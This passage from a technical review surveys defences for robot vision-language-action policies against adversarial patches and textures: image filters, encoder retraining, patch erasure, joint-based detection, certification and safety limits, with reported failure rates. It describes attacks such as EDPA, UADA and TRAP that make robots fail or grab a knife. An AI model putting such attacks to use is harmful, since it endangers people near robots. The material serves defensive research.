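As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial patch or texture against a robot in everyday use. The documented events are experiments and staged demonstrations. One involved VicOne's robot dog, which reacted to words on a flyer rather than to an optimised pattern.

The absence of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A robot that misses a bowl because of a patch looks much like one that misses it for ordinary reasons, and ordinary failures can be common, as OpenVLA's failure rates of 28% and 42% on the ROKAE arm show. To tell the two apart, an operator would have to keep the camera images from the failed run, notice the pattern, and run the policy again with the pattern covered or replaced by a harmless print. Even showing that the pattern caused the failure would not prove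 an attack, since a striped fence can also mislead a stereo camera.

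## Which defences work, and how far?

A defence has to work even when nobody has noticed the pattern. Researchers have tried filtering the camera image, erasing the patch from it, comparing it with the robot's joint readings, retraining the policy, and proving that a patch of limited size cannot change the robot's action much. Capping the robot's speed and force limits the damage if these defences fail.

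A defence needs a low failure rate under attack, but it also has to leave ordinary work undisturbed, since most robots will never encounter a patch. It should also hold up against an attacker who knows about it and optimises the pattern to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues warn that defences which clean the image can give a false sense of security unless tested against such an attacker.

### Filtering the camera image

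JPEG compression, blur, added noise and coarser colours are quick to apply, but they did almost nothing against Tex3D, the attack that recolours an object's surface. OpenVLA failed in 86.6% to 87.3% of attempts with these filters, compared with 88.1% without them. The filters mostly disturb fine detail, and Tex3D's smooth textures contain little of it. Other patterns meant for printing must still work when seen through a lens at low resolution, so a mild filter is unlikely to stop them. The comparison did not include an attacker who knew about the filters, but that hardly matters because the filters gave so little protection.

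Filters may be more useful for detecting attacks. Feature squeezing compares a model's output before and after the picture is filtered, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. Wang, Li and Xu scored it by the probability that a random attacked picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On OpenVLA, it averaged 0.90 to 0.93 for the seven optimised patches. On π0, it scored 0.995 for VLA-Hijack but only 0.57 for UPA-RFAS, although that patch did π0 little harm on most suites.

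### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues retrain OpenVLA's vision encoder so that it describes a patched picture in the same way as a clean one. With $E_0$ as the original encoder, $E$ as the retrained one, $x$ as a clean image and $x'$ as the same image with a patch, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(x')-E_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary pictures, and the second brings its behaviour on patched pictures closer to that. The patches come from EDPA, the team's own attack on image features. Training uses every intermediate version of a patch as well as the finished one, and restarts the patch from random pixels every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder does not just learn to ignore one pattern. The language model is unchanged, and the finished policy runs as fast as before.

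The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates before and after retraining, in per cent.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1 → 17.9 | 12.0 → 17.3 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 48.1 → 49.0 |
| random noise | 34.8 → 19.4 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 |
| UADA | 98.9 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 99.6 → 97.4 |
| UPA | 99.1 → 46.6 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 99.6 → 86.7 |
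| EDPA | 100 → 39.4 | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 73.9 | 100 → 91.2 |

Retraining lowers performance on ordinary scenes by about 1.5 percentage points and removes nearly all the harm from random noise. It helps much less against optimised patches, and on Long the robot still fails almost every time. The main results also don't distinguish between patches made for the original encoder and patches made for the retrained one. If all of them were made for the original, an attacker who knew of the defence would probably do better than the table suggests.

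*VLAGuard* adds protection for the policy's attention. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, sees clean pictures, while a second copy, the student, sees the same pictures with a patch. Training changes only the student's vision encoder, using four losses:

$$0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geometry}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

The feature loss keeps the student's image vectors close to the teacher's. The attention loss measures how much the two copies' attention differs when they produce an action. The geometry loss preserves the relations between image squares that matter for the instruction. The last loss compares how the two copies' attention shifts from frame to frame over four frames, because once a patch captures a policy's attention, the attention tends to stay there.

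Retraining the encoder cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under *VLAGuard*'s own attack from 100% to 25.9%, close to the original model's 23.2% with no patch in view. The failure rate on clean scenes rose by only 0.1 percentage points. This is one of the strongest simulated results for any defence, because the attacker had full access to the retrained encoder and optimised new patches against it. However, those patches were optimised for the same aim as the ones used in training, and an attacker who knows the defence could choose a different aim. *VLAGuard* also reports results for the UADA, UPA and EDPA attacks, but does not state that those patches were remade for the new encoder.

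*VLAGuard* also reports that the older defence by Xu and colleagues has a 96.6% failure rate under its attack. That comparison is hard to trust because it gives the older defence a 99.8% failure rate under EDPA on Object, where Xu and colleagues found 58.6%, and lists several of their other figures under the wrong attack.

The trials on a real PiPER arm covered five tasks, including pouring and opening a drawer, with 100 attempts per task and condition. With the patch in view, the defence raised average success from 23.0% to 67.4%, so about a third of the attempts still failed. Zhang and colleagues report a similar improvement, from 23.0% to 65.0%, for a version without the loss over time. Their result is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share two authors, the model of robot arm and the 23.0% starting figure.

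### Erasing the patch

A company that can't retrain its policy could instead edit the picture before the policy receives it. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own reactions to decide what to erase:

1. Find image regions that attract steady attention over time. Use the joint readings to work out where the arm should be, and discount the attention there.
2. Try nine edits on each of up to five regions, such as filling it with grey, blurring it or painting it over with the colours around it. Run the policy on each edited picture.
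3. Discard an edit unless it draws attention away from the region, and unless a different kind of edit leaves attention in the rest of the scene looking much the same.
4. Apply the best remaining edit for up to 20 control steps, then search again, with recently chosen regions back among the candidates.

To rank the edits, they use the score

$$J = r + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

where $r$ is the relative drop in attention on the region, $\Delta H$ is the reduction in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is the normal variation in that uncertainty. If an edit cuts a region's share of attention from 30% to 6%, $r$ is 0.8. A reduction in uncertainty equal to $s$ adds only 0.15, so attention mostly decides the ranking.

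In simulation, OpenVLA's success rate was 68.8% without a patch. The defence raised it from 0% to 52.9% under the UADA attack, from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA, from 0% to 54.6% under UPA-RFAS, and from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA. PAD, an older patch-removal method from image recognition, reached 40.8% under UADA. Success was only 7.1% when the program greyed out every suspicious region without testing the edits first. It was 4.2% when the program repeated the search at every step, perhaps because the policy then receives a differently edited scene each time.

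RECLAIM barely changed the overall success rate on clean scenes, but success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%. With only 20 clean attempts per suite, that drop could be chance. However, success on Long also fell by 25 percentage points with each of two harmless patches, a grey square and a scrambled patch, in 60 attempts each. Chance is unlikely to explain all these drops, so RECLAIM evidently erases things the robot needs during long tasks.

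The delay is a bigger obstacle. RECLAIM doubles the average decision time, from 265 to 549 milliseconds, and that average includes a full search that takes 5.9 seconds every 20 steps. A simulator can pause during the search, but a real arm would have to stand still for about six seconds in every eleven or keep moving on old information. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot or against an attacker who knew of it. RECLAIM also did little for a second policy, NORA, whose success under UADA rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% on clean scenes. Erasing would also be unsuitable for a texture on the bowl itself, since the robot needs to see the bowl.

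Repairing the policy's internal signals has worked less well than detecting the attack. In π0.5, the detector built by Horiba and colleagues caught 82% to 85% of patched pictures and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of clean ones. Suppressing the internal feature that marks the patch brought only the small gain described earlier, and suppressing it constantly cut success on clean scenes from 54.4% to 35.2%. On a smaller policy, SmolVLA, the defence raised success under frequent attack from 6.2% to 7.6% but lowered success on clean scenes from 41.4% to 36.6%, even with the detector. The tests used one kind of patch, in simulation.

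### Checking the picture against the joints

A patch can mislead a policy about where its arm is, but it cannot change the angles that the joint sensors report. Wang, Li and Xu use this to detect attacks. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibrated position, they compute which image squares should contain the end of the arm. They then examine the policy's own image vectors and score each square by how much more it resembles typical robot squares than typical background. With $w_k$ as square $k$'s share of the total resemblance, $p_k$ as its position and $R$ as the set of squares where the arm should be, the mismatch is

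$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k \min_{j\in R}\|p_k-p_j\|_2^2}$$

If everything robot-like lies where it should, given the positions of the joints, $D$ is zero. If a patch ten squares away holds a tenth of the total, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1\times 100}$, or about 3.2 squares. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program finds the squares outside the arm that contribute most to it and blocks attention to them one by one until the mismatch is small enough. The defence requires no retraining and no examples of attacks.

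The table shows success rates in per cent, without and with the defence. The "second arm" is the added picture of a robot arm described earlier.

| Model | Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | 78 → 79 | 73 → 73 | 68 → 65 | 53 → 55 |
| | VLA-Hijack | 0 → 64 | 0 → 73 | 1 → 70 | 7 → 42 |
| | EDPA | 0 → 68 | 0 → 67 | 0 → 68 | 1 → 45 |
| | second arm | 6 → 67 | 7 → 64 | 2 → 70 | 1 → 40 |
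| π0 | none | 95 → 94 | 95 → 94 | 93 → 94 | 85 → 85 |
| | VLA-Hijack | 12 → 84 | 25 → 97 | 40 → 94 | 8 → 82 |
| | second arm | 59 → 83 | 61 → 95 | 36 → 81 | 25 → 73 |

The defence restores most of the lost performance and has almost no effect on performance in clean scenes. It also worked on a real WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a printed UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be explained by chance, but it comes from a single task.

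With a threshold set using harmless noise patches, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked pictures on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. At OpenVLA's six pictures a second, 1.7% means about six false alarms a minute. This is tolerable if an alarm only hides a few squares for a moment, but not if every alarm stops the robot. The detector kept working when lighting and backgrounds changed, but it depends on the camera staying in place. A camera knocked a few degrees out of position also tends to raise the alarm, which is useful for maintenance but looks the same as an alarm caused by an attack.

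Wang, Li and Xu also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Patches that escaped detection did only about as much harm as random noise. This is encouraging, but the test covered only a variant of UADA on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. They also concede that the defence does not address attacks that distort the policy's perception of an object but not of the arm. Adversarial textures on objects may be such attacks, and the evaluation did not include them.

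### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can only cover the patches that somebody has tried. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, aim for a guarantee that holds for every patch up to a certain size. They cover parts of the picture with blank square masks at fixed positions, close enough together that any permitted patch lies entirely under at least one of them. For a patch with sides of up to $P$ pixels, masks with sides of $M$ pixels and a distance of $s$ pixels between neighbouring positions, this requires

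$$P \le M - s + 1$$

Masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels, for example, can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

At each decision, the policy first predicts an action chunk $A_i$ with mask $i$ in place. It then adds every mask $j$ in turn as a second cover and predicts a chunk $A_{i,j}$. The robot may execute $A_i$ as a certified action only if

$$d(A_{i,j},A_i)\le \tau\,Q_{i,j}\quad\text{for every } j$$

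Here $d$ is the difference between two chunks, $Q_{i,j}$ is close to the largest difference that this pair of masks causes on clean scenes, and $\tau$ is a tolerance common to all pairs. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $Q_{i,j}$.) The check does not require the patch's location, because one of the second masks must cover the patch completely. The prediction under that mask cannot depend on the patch, and $A_i$ is close to it because $A_i$ is close to all the double-masked predictions.

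The guarantee therefore concerns the consistency of actions. If every decision in an attempt passes the test, each executed chunk is within the tolerance of what the policy would have predicted from the same position with the patch covered up. This holds for any patch, even one that moves between decisions, and even if the attacker knows all about the defence, as long as the altered area fits into a square of $P$ by $P$ pixels in every camera view. The actions may still be wrong or unsafe. To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues must also assume that the robot completes its task whenever its actions stay this close to the masked predictions.

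The paper doesn't state the patch size behind its main results. The only size it gives is 38 pixels, in a test of how the settings affect performance. A patch that size covers 2.9% of an image 224 pixels wide, while most simulated attacks use patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5%. A certificate for 38 pixels would not cover those attacks, and certifying larger patches lowered both the success rate and the share of certified attempts. A patterned tablecloth is far too large for any such certificate. An adversarial bowl might be within the limit at first, then exceed it as the wrist camera approaches and the bowl fills more of the image.

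The table shows how often the defended robot succeeded under attack, and how often it succeeded with every decision certified. Both figures are percentages averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, further trained with masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
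| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

OpenVLA's 94% under attack is well above the roughly 76% it normally achieves without an attack, so the further training must have improved the model itself. When no mask passes the test, the robot executes the most consistent candidate found, without any guarantee. Lu and colleagues chose a tolerance that may reject up to half of all clean attempts, so an uncertified attempt is not a sign of attack. A looser tolerance would reject fewer clean attempts but give a weaker guarantee.

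On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both the patch and the defence. Of those 6 successes, 3 were fully certified. With so few attempts, the improvement from 4 to 6 could be chance.

The certificate also takes a lot of computation. With 64 masks, a number from one of the tests, each decision takes at least 66 runs of the policy. At OpenVLA's speed, those runs would take 11 seconds one after another, and several times longer if the first masks failed the test.

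### After the patch has gone

Even perfect detection of a patch doesn't undo the movements it has already caused. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu and colleagues measured how much damage remains after attacks of different lengths. Working in simulation, they digitally pasted EDPA patches into the images from both of OpenVLA-OFT's cameras. They started counting once the patch's effect on the policy's actions was larger, at two decisions in a row, than 95% of the changes seen under a random patch. After a set number of action chunks, each lasting 0.4 seconds, they removed the patch and let the policy continue with the same number of steps left as in the comparison runs.

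The comparison is valid only if a restored simulation continues exactly as the original did. LIBERO's standard snapshots omit the gripper's current command and some details of the scene, which is enough to change the next action. Wu and colleagues also saved this missing information and checked that replayed runs repeated the original actions and ended the same way.

Besides a random patch, the controls were the artificial errors described earlier, which match the patch's errors in size. With $\rho$ as the average size of the error that the EDPA patch caused at a given decision, and $u$ as a random direction whose entries have an average size of $m(u)$, the artificial error is

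$$\eta = \rho\,\frac{u}{m(u)}$$

They either drew a new $u$ for every chunk or kept the same $u$ throughout, because steady errors might be harder to correct than errors that partly cancel out. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot still completed its task. Without any disturbance, it completed the task every time.

| Suite | Chunks since onset | EDPA patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
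|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| | 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| | 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| | 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| | 1 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| | 2 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| | 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

On both suites, the lasting harm grew with the length of the attack. After five chunks on Long, the gap between the EDPA patch and errors in one direction was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), and it appeared in all ten tasks. The original OpenVLA showed a similar effect. After five chunks, it recovered about 39 percentage points less often from the EDPA patch than from a random one.

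Collisions do not fully explain the loss. On Long, the attacked arm touched the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 3.9 under a random patch, but on Goal the arm hardly touched anything and the loss was just as large. The failed attempts ended only when the robot ran out of steps, so returning the arm to a known starting position after removing a patch would probably help, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

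The recovery adapter is a small set of extra parameters that takes over from the original policy. Its training examples come from positions where the original policy would fail with the patch in view but succeed without it. The adapter receives the patched image and learns to produce the action the original policy would produce from the clean one. In the tests, the patch stayed in view after the adapter took over. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

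| Suite | Training | Takes over after 1 chunk | Takes over after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | none | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| | altered colours and lighting | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| | patches on ordinary recordings | 48.7 | 21.8 |
| | recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 |
| Goal | none | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| | altered colours and lighting | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| | patches on ordinary recordings | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| | recovery adapter | 88.1 | 39.3 |

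The adapter helps a great deal if it takes over within 0.4 seconds, but no more than ordinary training with patches does. The timing matters far more than the choice between the adapter and ordinary training. Success on clean scenes stayed about the same. The tests used new patches made by the same method, not patches made by an attacker who knew about the adapter. A preset timer, rather than a detector, switched the adapter on.

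These results suggest that any defence that works while the robot is running must act quickly. RECLAIM searches for a patch only every 20 steps, while one chunk in these tests lasts eight steps. The joint check can examine every picture, but a policy such as π0 executes 16 to 25 actions before it processes a new picture, so even an instant alarm may come one chunk too late.

### Limits that ignore the camera

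Factories already use safeguards that do not depend on a policy choosing good actions. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots and their installations, safety-rated functions can cap the arm's speed and force, keep it inside a fixed workspace, and slow or stop it when a person comes near. These functions typically rely on joint sensors, force measurements, light curtains or laser scanners. A patch in front of the policy's camera does not change those readings, and knowing the limits does not help an attacker exceed them through the policy.

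A speed limit makes a large difference against attacks that push an action to its extreme. In LIBERO, the largest command is a shift of 5 centimetres, which at 20 commands a second adds up to 1 metre per second. The standard limits an arm that a person is guiding manually at reduced speed to 0.25 metres per second. Applying the same limit here would cut the energy of an impact to a sixteenth, because energy grows with the square of speed. It would also slow down every task, even when there is no attack.

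How independent the protection is depends on its sensors. If a camera measures the distance to the nearest person, a pattern might distort that measurement too, as the projected checkerboard did with stereo vision on vehicles. Scanners and contact sensors do not have this weakness.

Limits on speed, force and workspace don't stop a robot from doing the wrong thing within those limits. A robot that TRAP has redirected can pick up a knife instead of a carrot without exceeding any of them. It can also pack the wrong medicine, pour water over a laptop or let go of a glass. A blade can cut at forces that would be harmless from a blunt gripper, so the risk of injury depends as much on the tool and the objects within reach as on the arm. A robot that freezes also stays within every limit, even if it was supposed to take a pan off the stove. A company can prevent some of these harms by keeping knives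 and other dangerous objects out of the robot's reach, but a household robot often needs them for its work, and ISO 10218 does not cover household robots.
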